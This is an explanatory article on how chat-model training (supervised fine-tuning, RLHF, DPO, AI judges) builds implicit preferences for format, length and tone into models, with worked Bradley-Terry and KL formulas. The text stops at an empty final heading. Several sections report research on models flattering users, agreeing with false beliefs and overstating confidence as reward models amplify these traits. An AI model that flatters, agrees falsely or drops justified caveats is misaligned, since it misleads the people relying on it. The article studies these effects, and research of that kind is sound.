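# Implicit user preferences for format and style as training objectives

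## How a chat model is trained and what style consists of

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers shape a model's answers partly by showing people two answers to the same question, recording which one they prefer, and training the model to produce more answers like it. People respond to accuracy, but also to layout, length, ease of reading and tone, often without mentioning it. Training then builds these preferences into the model, including those that no written guideline asks for, which are called implicit preferences. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the goals that developers train models towards, gives "well-organized response formats and more user-friendly speaking styles" as examples.

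### The parts of style

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep. The answer could be a plain paragraph:

> Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the refrigerator. They should go in within two hours of cooking. It's best to leave the shells on until you eat the eggs, because a peeled egg dries out and picks up smells from other food.

It could also look like this:

> Great question, and good on you for cooking ahead!
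>
> #### Storing hard-boiled eggs
>
> - **Shelf life:** Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the refrigerator.
> - **Chilling:** They should be refrigerated within two hours of cooking.
> - **Shells:** The shells should stay on until you eat the eggs, because a peeled egg dries out and picks up smells from other food.

The advice is word for word the same, but the style differs. Style is how an answer is presented, as opposed to its content, and it includes format, length, tone and readability.

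Format is the visible layout, including headings, lists, bold text, tables, emojis and paragraph breaks. Chat models usually produce it in Markdown, a notation in which, for example, asterisks around a word make it bold. Length is the easiest part of style to measure. The plain version has 40 words and the formatted one has 56, and all 16 extra words are in the greeting, the heading and the bold labels. Tone is the attitude that the wording conveys. Here it comes from the greeting, which some readers will find warm and others ingratiating.

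Readability, how easily a given reader can take in the text, is harder to measure. A formula based on word and sentence length would score the shared sentences the same in both versions. But a reader looking only for the advice about shells may find it faster in the list, and one who wants a single number gets it from the first line of the plain paragraph. Researchers therefore also collect readers' ratings or test their comprehension.

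Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several openly documented chat models, divides the subject differently in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He mostly uses "style" for the manner of an answer and lists format alongside it. He illustrates manner with two replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and picking out the one or two points that matter most. The second reply is kinder, but it also contains advice that the first lacks. Style and content usually change together in real answers, and the egg answers avoid this only because they are artificial.

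Even in the egg example, a person who picks the formatted version is picking the list, the greeting and the extra length together, so we can't tell from the choice alone which of them led to it.

### The training steps

A chat model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web, books, code and other documents. Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of his 2026 course that this text often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. When Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completed the sentence with George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, answered in two sentences.

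A base model can imitate almost any style found on the web but has no settled style for answering questions. Taste influences the model at most a little at this stage. It may do so through data filtering, since laboratories gather 10 to 20 times more text than they use, and the text they keep affects which kinds of writing the model can best reproduce.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token prediction but trains only on prompts (requests to the model) paired with example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that became standard. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and used about 13,000 prompts to turn the base model GPT-3 into the first stage of InstructGPT.

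Style preferences enter fine-tuning through the example answers that the model learns to imitate. If those answers open with a greeting and use bullet points, the trained model will tend to do the same. Developers want some of this imitation. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data went into a model, describes fine-tuning as the step that teaches the "desired format and style". Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* that text written by other language models has largely replaced human writing at this step. A newer model can therefore pick up an older model's formatting habits without any person having chosen them.

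Once the model can answer questions, developers collect comparisons between its answers, because judging which answer is better is easier than writing a good one or defining "helpful". An annotator (a person who writes, rates or compares answers to produce training data) reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. This step only produces data and does not yet optimise the model.

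Paid annotators are one of several sources of preference data. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, shows a ChatGPT screen that offers a user two answers side by side. On Arena, a public site formerly named Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and may declare a tie. Many chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. Some of these interfaces record how strong a preference is, but before training, developers commonly reduce the record to which answer was preferred, leaving out the strength of the preference and the person's reasons for it.

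Preferences for style enter training most easily at this stage, because annotators' written instructions can't cover everything and annotators rely on their own taste for the rest. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the textbook, Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. In the chapter on preference data, he lists wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference comparisons into the finished model, and considers them easier to detect and reduce than flattery.

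Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to read a prompt and an answer and output a single score. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. It can then score answers that no annotator has read. The single score combines correctness and layout, so if annotators tended to pick answers with lists, a list can raise the score of a wrong answer as well as a right one.

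Ouyang and colleagues checked how far their reward models depended on particular annotators. They split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the team rather than one person's quirks. But the test can't rule out that they learned a taste all the annotators shared, such as a fondness for long answers.

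The next step, reinforcement learning, is trial and error guided by a score. The training data is now only prompts. The model writes answers to them, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Training maximises the score minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model as it stood before this step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the trained model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. The whole sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

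Reinforcement learning adds no preferences of its own, but it can push the model strongly towards those already in the reward model. Lambert describes a familiar case in which longer answers score higher, so the model becomes wordy. In GRPO, a widely used method that *WildTrace* also describes, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score higher than the others. When the answers in a group agree in content, style alone may determine which ones score higher.

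Many developers now add a further round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests. This kind of check does not reward a friendly opening. Lambert reports that computing effort has shifted towards such rewards, while training on human preferences continues but evolves more slowly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same goal as RLHF and also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF and takes less compute because it uses no separate reward model and the model writes no new answers during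 training. The model learns style directly from the pairs, so if the preferred answers have more headings than the rejected ones, DPO will tend to make headings more likely.

Lambert's appendix gives an example of this. He asked two versions of a Tülu 3 model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), one from before DPO and one from after, "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The earlier version wrote four plain paragraphs. The later one wrote a longer answer with numbered points, bold labels and separate parts for applications and challenges, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO designed to limit length. Lambert judges that the two answers contain similar information. One pair of answers is not enough to tell how common the change is.

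Changes like this gave RLHF a reputation as "just style transfer". The 2023 paper *LIMA* similarly proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which formats to use with people. Lambert thinks this theory badly understates the effect of the later steps. He points to OLMoE, a small open model whose average on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers updated only the training after pretraining. This gain supports his view of later training as a whole, but it does not show how much came from learning preferences.

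### Annotators, AI judges and users

Most of a chatbot's users are not among the people whose choices trained it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were mainly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who were paid to follow the researchers' instructions and could not see the setting in which a customer would use an answer. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons went to a single annotator to save money. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still lists unrepresentative annotators among the limits of this kind of training. In the eggs example, someone who wants to paste the advice into a text message has good reason to prefer the plain paragraph, but an annotator comparing the two versions on a work screen can't know that.

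A large share of comparisons now comes from AI judges, language models that rate or compare answers in place of people. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. He says that AI feedback has become the default, though leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI data is consistent but systematically biased. Training with a judge can also skip the comparison stage. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the judge's score from 0 to 9 directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

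AI judges and people can prefer different formats. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, close to the 53% of the fifth judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people and 30 pairs, and all five judges date from 2025 or earlier. Judges also differ from one another on length. In Soumik's tests, Google's and Meta's models tended to prefer longer answers, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length-related bias in three judges and none in a fourth.

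Judges that disagree about which answer is better may still agree on the qualities of each. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 AI judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and level of detail. The study excluded two judges that were heavily swayed by the order of the answers. Among the other 19, judges that picked different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. On one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 found the same plan more specific, but they split 8 to 11 over which was better. On 21 cases that had divided the models, seven human raters agreed 92.8% of the time on the qualities but only 57.6% of the time on the winner. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how much weight each judge gives to a quality. Datasets also differ in how they weight qualities. The wordier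 answer tended to be preferred in a dataset named Nectar and rejected in another, PPE Best-of-K.

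## What makes a preference implicit

Researchers use the word "implicit" in several senses, and they often contrast implicit preferences with "values", as if the two differed in subject.

### Preferences and values as goals

Yao and colleagues sort the goals of alignment (making models behave as people want) into three levels. At the lowest level, human instructions, a model only has to complete the tasks people give it. At the next, human preferences, it must also complete them in the way people like, so a correct answer that is too brief or hard to read falls short. They mainly mean "implicit or generic" preferences, which show in behaviour, and their examples include good formats and friendly speaking styles. At the highest level, human values, developers write down what is good and bad as principles, such as the widely used "helpful, honest and harmless", and train the model to apply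 them.

They give three main reasons for ranking values above preferences. A model trained on a limited number of examples may not learn a pattern that carries over to new questions. Annotators' choices contain biases and contradictions, so the trained model may treat similar questions differently. People can read a written principle, which makes it easier to check what developers are training a model to do.

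There is some evidence that people's choices between answers are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about users, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then used only the "much better" choices to test models. The sample was small, and the comparisons were about memory rather than style. Still, a liking for bullet points will probably make an answer seem slightly better more often than much better, so style preferences may be among the less stable ones.

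But written principles are unstable too, because people and models interpret them differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, and asked them whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. The three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principle. The researchers designed the questions to force a choice between two values, so the judges would probably disagree less about ordinary requests. The researchers also found questions on which the models gave very different answers that all passed, so the spec couldn't be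 used to choose the best one.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) found similar gaps in preference data. For pairs of answers in two safety datasets, it used GPT-4o to decide which answer each of 21 principles from an earlier project favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. In other pairs no principle favoured either answer, which left the choice to the annotator's taste. Even where the principles agreed, annotators chose the other answer in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures depend on GPT-4o's reading of the principles, and the annotators had not worked from that list.

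*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes the general difficulty of comparing two answers. An annotator or AI judge has to interpret the request and decide which principles apply and which of them takes priority. Yao and colleagues partly concede this, noting that nobody has fixed a stable order of priority among helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They also observe that models trained with written principles still learn mostly from examples made to fit those principles.

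So the argument from stability gives values only a weak advantage. The argument from readability is stronger, because people can dispute a written rule before training starts, which they can't do with a taste no one has noticed. But this advantage comes from writing the criterion down, and developers can do that for bullet points as easily as for honesty.

### Three senses of "implicit"

When researchers call a preference implicit, they may mean that the person never stated it, that the trainer inferred it from a choice, or that the training objective does not name it. Often all of these hold, as when an annotator silently picks the answer with a list and training uses only the choice. But they can also come apart:

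| Case | Did the person state the liking? | Did the trainer infer it from a choice? | Does the objective name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator explains that one answer sounded rude, but training uses only the choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| A developer studies silent choices and then writes the rule "use few lists" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Users ask for fewer lists in a survey, and the developer writes the same rule | Yes | No | Yes |
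| A model copies the headings in its example answers, which nobody asked for | No | No | No |

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, use "implicit" only for what the user leaves unsaid. In their example, a user who doesn't feel comfortable sharing a real-time location asks for a way to keep family members updated. A service that automatically sends the location on arrival would fit the user's words but ignore a wider wish for privacy. Li and colleagues train a reward model that writes a critique of how well an answer respects such wishes before scoring it, so the preference is explicit in the training signal even though the user has not stated it.

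A preference is implicit in training if it enters only through examples, choices or behaviour, and no written criterion names it. This distinction matters because people can inspect and change a preference only when a written criterion names it. Even a preference that an annotator stated clearly is implicit if the developer discards the statement and keeps only the choice.

Preferences about style can therefore be explicit. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators had to put correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when two answers were otherwise tied. Buyl and colleagues give "maximize output length" as an example of a principle, one of the easiest to check because a program can count the characters. A rule can also be only partly explicit. The audit's rule limits when length may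 count but does not say whether the longer or the shorter answer should win, so annotators still decide that by taste.

Values can also be implicit. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an early dataset, for which the company largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A model trained on those choices learns something about harm, which is a matter of values, without a written definition of it. Yao and colleagues' own examples also mix preferences with values. They list "no offensive content" beside "more detailed answers" as generic preferences, and they discuss Anthropic's data under values even though annotators chose by their own understanding of the terms. Their three levels combine two separate questions, what a goal is about and how it reaches the model, and only the second determines whether a preference is implicit.

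### Hedging, length, flattery and refusals

The subject of a preference still matters when deciding how to handle it. Some features that look like style also change what a reader believes or does, so satisfying a preference for them may not be harmless.

Hedging is wording that marks a claim as uncertain. "Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week" and "Hard-boiled eggs keep for exactly a week" differ by one word, but only the first tells the reader that the limit is approximate. A request about style can therefore affect whether a response is true. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test questions, the user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a punchy paragraph saying that a move to cloud computing will definitely save half the company's IT costs, with no caveats. A model that treats caveats as clutter would tell the board that the savings are certain when nobody can know that. Voters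 may also reward unwarranted confidence without asking for it. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, notes that longer and more confident answers may beat cautious ones even when the information is of similar quality.

Extra words that only repeat the answer do no harm beyond taking time to read. More often, a longer answer also contains more. If an editor shortens the egg answer by cutting the advice to refrigerate the eggs within two hours, the reader may leave them out overnight. Length can also vary with other features in ways that are hard to foresee. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for differences between models and prompts, answers that sided with the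 person were on average about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A developer who rewards brevity may therefore also reward agreement. In one of the paper's training experiments, a penalty on length made a model express more confidence while its accuracy fell.

Flattery covers both praise and agreement. "Great question" at the top of the egg answer leaves the advice unchanged, and a reader can ignore it. Telling someone who treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong is a judgement on the facts, and they may not apologise as a result. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models and AI judges, counts flattery as a bias partly because it can reinforce a user's false beliefs. An annotator who likes encouraging answers may be choosing them for the praise, the agreement or both.

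The wording of a refusal can matter as much as the decision to refuse. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child. The chatbot could refuse by saying "I can't help with that" or "I can't give you a dose, but a pharmacist can work it out from your child's weight". Only the second reply tells the parent what to do next. The first may also sound like an accusation, which could lead the parent to stop asking.

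Each of these features is partly style and partly content. Researchers can add padding, praise or an apology to an answer without changing its advice, but removing a justified hedge, an agreement or a referral to a pharmacist would change what the answer claims or the help it gives. People's preference for these features is therefore partly a preference for content.

### When a liking is a bias

Some preferences in a trained model do not come from what people liked. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after randomly swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. When half were swapped, the labels carried no information about what people preferred, but the models' scores still tended to rise with length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels. A developer has no reason to preserve a preference that arises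 this way.

People usually do like the feature, but it is hard to tell whether training gives it too much weight. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines length bias as a tendency to favour longer answers of comparable or lower quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* counts a preference for lists as a bias when prose would suit the answer better. Both definitions are sensible, but applying them requires already knowing how good or suitable each answer is. People who run open voting sites usually don't know this, and *compar:IA* acknowledges that the influence of style is hard to separate from users' real preferences.

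Lamparth and colleagues give a more exact definition. They start from a "true reward", R, which stands for how good an answer really is, and describe each answer by a set of features, such as its length, its number of bullet points and how much it hedges. A feature is spurious if it adds nothing to a prediction of R once we know the prompt and all the other features:

> average R, given the prompt and all the features = average R, given the prompt and all the features except this one

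If the two averages differ, the feature is structurally relevant. For the eggs question, we would collect many answers that differ in their number of bullet points but match in length, tone and every other feature on the list. If the answers with more bullet points are no better on average, the bullet points are spurious for this question.

One objection is that a list can carry information. The numbers in a recipe show the order of the steps and help the cook find the right place again after looking away. Removing them would make the recipe worse even if every sentence stayed the same. Under the definition, a feature is spurious only if it makes no difference on practically all the prompts in the collection. If the collection includes enough recipes, lists therefore count as structurally relevant, even though a model that writes condolences in bullet points is clearly overusing them. It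 is often more useful to ask whether training overweights lists for a particular kind of request than whether lists are spurious in general.

Lamparth and colleagues accept that many features are partly informative. Length is their main example, because a longer answer may be more complete but may also contain more padding. They describe the two classes as a summary of a continuous scale. The definition also assumes that each feature can vary independently of the others. This fails for anything counted inside an answer, since a ten-word reply cannot contain twenty bullet points.

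A larger problem is that researchers can't tell from comparisons alone which features are spurious, just as they can't tell from a choice between the two egg answers what decided it. If the more detailed answer in every pair also has more bullet points, a reward model that rewards detail and one that rewards bullet points will predict the same choices, however many pairs the researchers collect. They need other evidence, such as an experiment that changes only the bullet points or an independent measure of quality.

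The definition also doesn't specify what R should include. If R measures only whether readers learn how to store eggs, a friendly greeting is probably spurious, but if R also measures how pleasant the exchange was, the greeting may be structurally relevant, because some people enjoy it. Someone has to decide whether enjoyment counts as part of a good answer, and the decision may differ between a chatbot that people use for company and one that explains food safety.

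### The reasons behind a choice

One way to learn what a choice meant is to ask the annotator. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) used HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators write down why they preferred an answer. In one example, a user tells the chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In the first answer, the chatbot apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase the problem in English. In the second, it says it does not understand the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The annotator slightly preferred the second answer.

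That answer is also longer, at 53 words against 21, and identifies exactly which words caused the trouble. The annotator's written reason, though, was about tone. The annotator found the shorter answer a little snarky and the request for English dismissive, and thought the longer one more open to a playful message. A developer who saw only the choice could reasonably conclude that the annotator likes detail, and might train the model to write longer replies when the annotator wanted more considerate ones.

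This matters for methods that try to make implicit preferences explicit. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model suggests principles that could explain a set of choices, and the method keeps those that predict the choices best. Bell and colleagues instead derived principles from the annotators' written reasons, and added others from a survey that asked people how AI should behave. Of 51 participants, 41 personally preferred the resulting set of ten principles to a set made by Inverse Constitutional AI. Half of the ten came from the survey, so the result does not show how much the written reasons helped. When 50 other participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set.

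People also mention different things when they explain a choice than when they describe in advance what they want. Bell and colleagues searched for words related to several themes and found tone in 3.6% of the reasons in HelpSteer2 but in 25.5% of the survey statements. Directness was more common in the reasons (14.2%) than in the statements (8.3%). These figures don't show that tone hardly affects choices, because the two groups did different tasks and a keyword search can miss a reason that someone phrased unusually. Bell and colleagues also point out that annotators have little cause to mention a quality that both answers already have. An annotator may care a great deal about politeness, but it doesn't explain a choice between two equally polite chatbots.

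Written reasons can also be unreliable. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page for the justification secretly presented the rejected answer as the person's choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Wu also recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

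These experiments show that people can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice, but not that most reasons are invented. Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text with little at stake, and some of their justifications after a swap still matched the answer they had originally chosen. The annotator's comments about the "flurk" answers are better evidence than the choice alone, especially since they point to particular words. A researcher could check them by rewriting the curt answer in a kinder tone at the same length and seeing whether annotators still rejected it.

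### Revealed, stated and considered preferences

Economists have long distinguished between what people choose and what they say they want. The theory of revealed preference goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to explain consumers' behaviour from what they buy, without assumptions about what goes on in their minds. Stated preferences are the answers people give when asked directly. Economists collect them in surveys to value things that no shop sells, such as cleaner air. In training, an annotator's choice is a revealed preference, and a written reason or survey response is a stated one.

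Neither is a perfect guide to what a person wants. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that people sometimes choose for reasons other than their own preference, such as to follow a social rule. Annotators are an obvious case, since they are paid to follow a developer's instructions. In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, John Harsanyi separated the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Philosophers also call these informed or considered preferences.

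Considered preferences can help developers tell a preference they should satisfy from a bias they should correct. Suppose an annotator picks a long answer because it looks thorough, then learns that the second half only repeats the first. If the annotator now prefers the short answer, the original choice rested on a mistake, and training on it would teach the model to look thorough. If someone knows that a friendly greeting adds no information and still likes it, there is no mistake to correct. The same test separates a liking for plain, direct sentences from a liking for false certainty, since few people would want the more confident answer after learning that the confidence was unjustified.

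The test is hard to carry out. Annotators rarely have time to check every claim, and a developer who guesses what they would want on reflection may substitute the developer's own taste. More fundamentally, Wu cites psychological research suggesting that people often form a preference while answering the question instead of recalling one they already had, so someone choosing between two layouts may have no settled preference to discover. Wu recommends asking people to commit to their criteria before they choose, which would at least put some of those criteria in writing.

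## Why training can enlarge a slight preference: the theory

A trained model may put lists in nearly every answer even though the people who compared answers only slightly preferred lists. This can happen even when training works exactly as designed. It follows from two formulas, one that turns people's choices into scores and one that turns those scores into a new model.

### From choices to scores

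Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

> P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the scores are equal, people choose A 50% of the time. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises this to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so if people choose A 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

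Nobody can observe these scores directly. Developers estimate them, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, by adjusting the reward model until it minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

> loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice the annotator made.

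To follow a style feature through this step, we can write the reward as content plus style:

> r = c + w × s

Here c is the score for what the answer says, s is 1 if the answer has a list and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight on lists. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers to the eggs question that differ only in whether they have a list, and choose the list 55 times. The content score is the same for both answers and cancels, so the predicted choice depends only on w. Each choice of the list raises w and each choice of the plain answer lowers it, with a larger change when the model had given that choice a lower probability. The changes balance when the model predicts a 55% chance of choosing the list, which happens at w = 0.20.

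Adding the right weight on lists lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.688. Because fitting minimizes the loss, the reward model still learns that weight, which then also applies to pairs that differ in content. If the plain answer's content is better by a full point, the reward model gives the list answer a 31% chance of winning, compared with 27% without the weight.

More data doesn't remove the weight a reward model gives to a slight preference that most annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which analyses how an annotator's condition at the time of rating affects training, points out that independent deviations shrink when many choices are combined, while a systematic shift can persist into the reward model. One annotator's odd choices will mostly cancel against another's, but extra comparisons only measure a shared preference more precisely.

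### From scores to habits

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximises

> average reward − β × distance from the reference model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the answers the new model gives. When β is small, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is small.

This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Treat the probability of each possible answer as a number we can set freely, as long as they all add up to 1. At the best setting, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. So the reward minus β × ln(new probability / reference probability) has to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

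> new probability = reference probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare two answers, Z cancels:

> new odds = reference odds × exp(gap in reward / β)

The odds therefore change exponentially with the difference in reward, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

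Now suppose the reference model uses lists in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4. The annotators' slight liking gives lists an advantage of 0.20. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds of a list are multiplied by | Share of answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |
| 0.02 | about 23,000 | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by the annotators' ratio of 55 to 45. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by that ratio raised to the tenth power, and at β = 0.05, to the twentieth.

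Researchers use values in this range. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) set β to 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. They found that DPO made lists and bold text more frequent than in the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02 in their experiment penalising length.

The result is more extreme with no penalty. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A model trained only to maximise reward would give the first answer every time. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse", and they show that even a perfect reward model would not prevent it, because the training objective causes it.

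Whether this is a fault depends on what the 55% stands for. It could mean that every annotator leans slightly towards lists, or that 55 people in 100 always want lists and 45 never do. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry fit gives lists the same 0.20 reward advantage, and training at β = 0.05 produces lists 93% of the time. Hardly anyone has reason to complain in the first case, but in the second almost half the users keep getting a layout they dislike.

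Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. If 55% of users preferred a list and 45% preferred another format, the model would then use a list 55% of the time. This preserves the minority's format but doesn't please more people. If the model can't tell its users apart, always using a list suits 55% of them, while mixing the formats this way suits 50.5% on average. To suit more than 55%, the model would have to learn what each user wants.

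### The assumptions behind the example

The 65% figure assumes that the rewards keep their scale from the Bradley-Terry model. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Doubling all the rewards leaves every ranking unchanged, but it would raise our model's share of lists from 65% to 93%. We can therefore learn little from a value of β unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

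DPO preserves the reward's scale if it trains on people's original choices, because it directly fits β × ln(new probability / reference probability) as the reward. But developers often add a step between collecting those choices and running DPO. In Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and training paired the best with the worst. A reward model that gives lists a bonus of only 0.20 will rank the list version first every time the content is equal, so a 55% preference among people would become a 100% preference in the final model.

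Best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one to show, can also enlarge a slight preference. If the answers are otherwise equally good, even a tiny bonus for lists makes the reward model pick an answer with a list whenever there is one. If 20% of answers contain lists, that happens 59% of the time for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16.

The example also assumes that lists are independent of everything else in the answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that doesn't need this. They developed it for agreement with a user's false beliefs, but it applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. In the notation used here:

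> change in share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

In this formula, p is the feature's share in the reference model, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers with and without the feature. If lists are independent of content, the formula gives the same 65% as before. If the content of list answers is 0.1 points worse, the advantage shrinks to 0.10 and the share reaches only 40%. If it is 0.3 points worse, lists become rarer than they were before training.

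The averages in this formula give great weight to the highest scores. Suppose 99 out of 100 list answers score 0.3 below the plain ones, and the remaining one scores 2 points above. At β = 1, lists fall from 20% of answers to 17%. At β = 0.1, nearly every answer is a list answer of the rare, high-scoring kind. So a developer who tests a reward model on typical answers, and finds that those with some feature score slightly lower, can't be sure that training will make the feature less common.

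The factor p × (1 − p) also matters because it is close to zero when the reference model almost always or almost never uses the feature. With the same advantage of 0.20 and β at 0.1, a feature that starts in 1% of answers reaches only 7%, while one that starts in half of them reaches 88%. A slight liking for emojis would therefore have little effect on a model that rarely uses them, at least in a single round of training. If developers use the trained model as the reference for another round, the growth continues from there.

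Finally, the calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real models have limited capacity, and developers stop training after a fixed amount of computing or when the answers start to get worse, so the 65% is better read as the point that training moves towards. Shapira and colleagues tested whether it moves in the predicted direction, using public reward models and questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the direction the theory predicts, though not the size of the change.

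### What comparisons cannot separate

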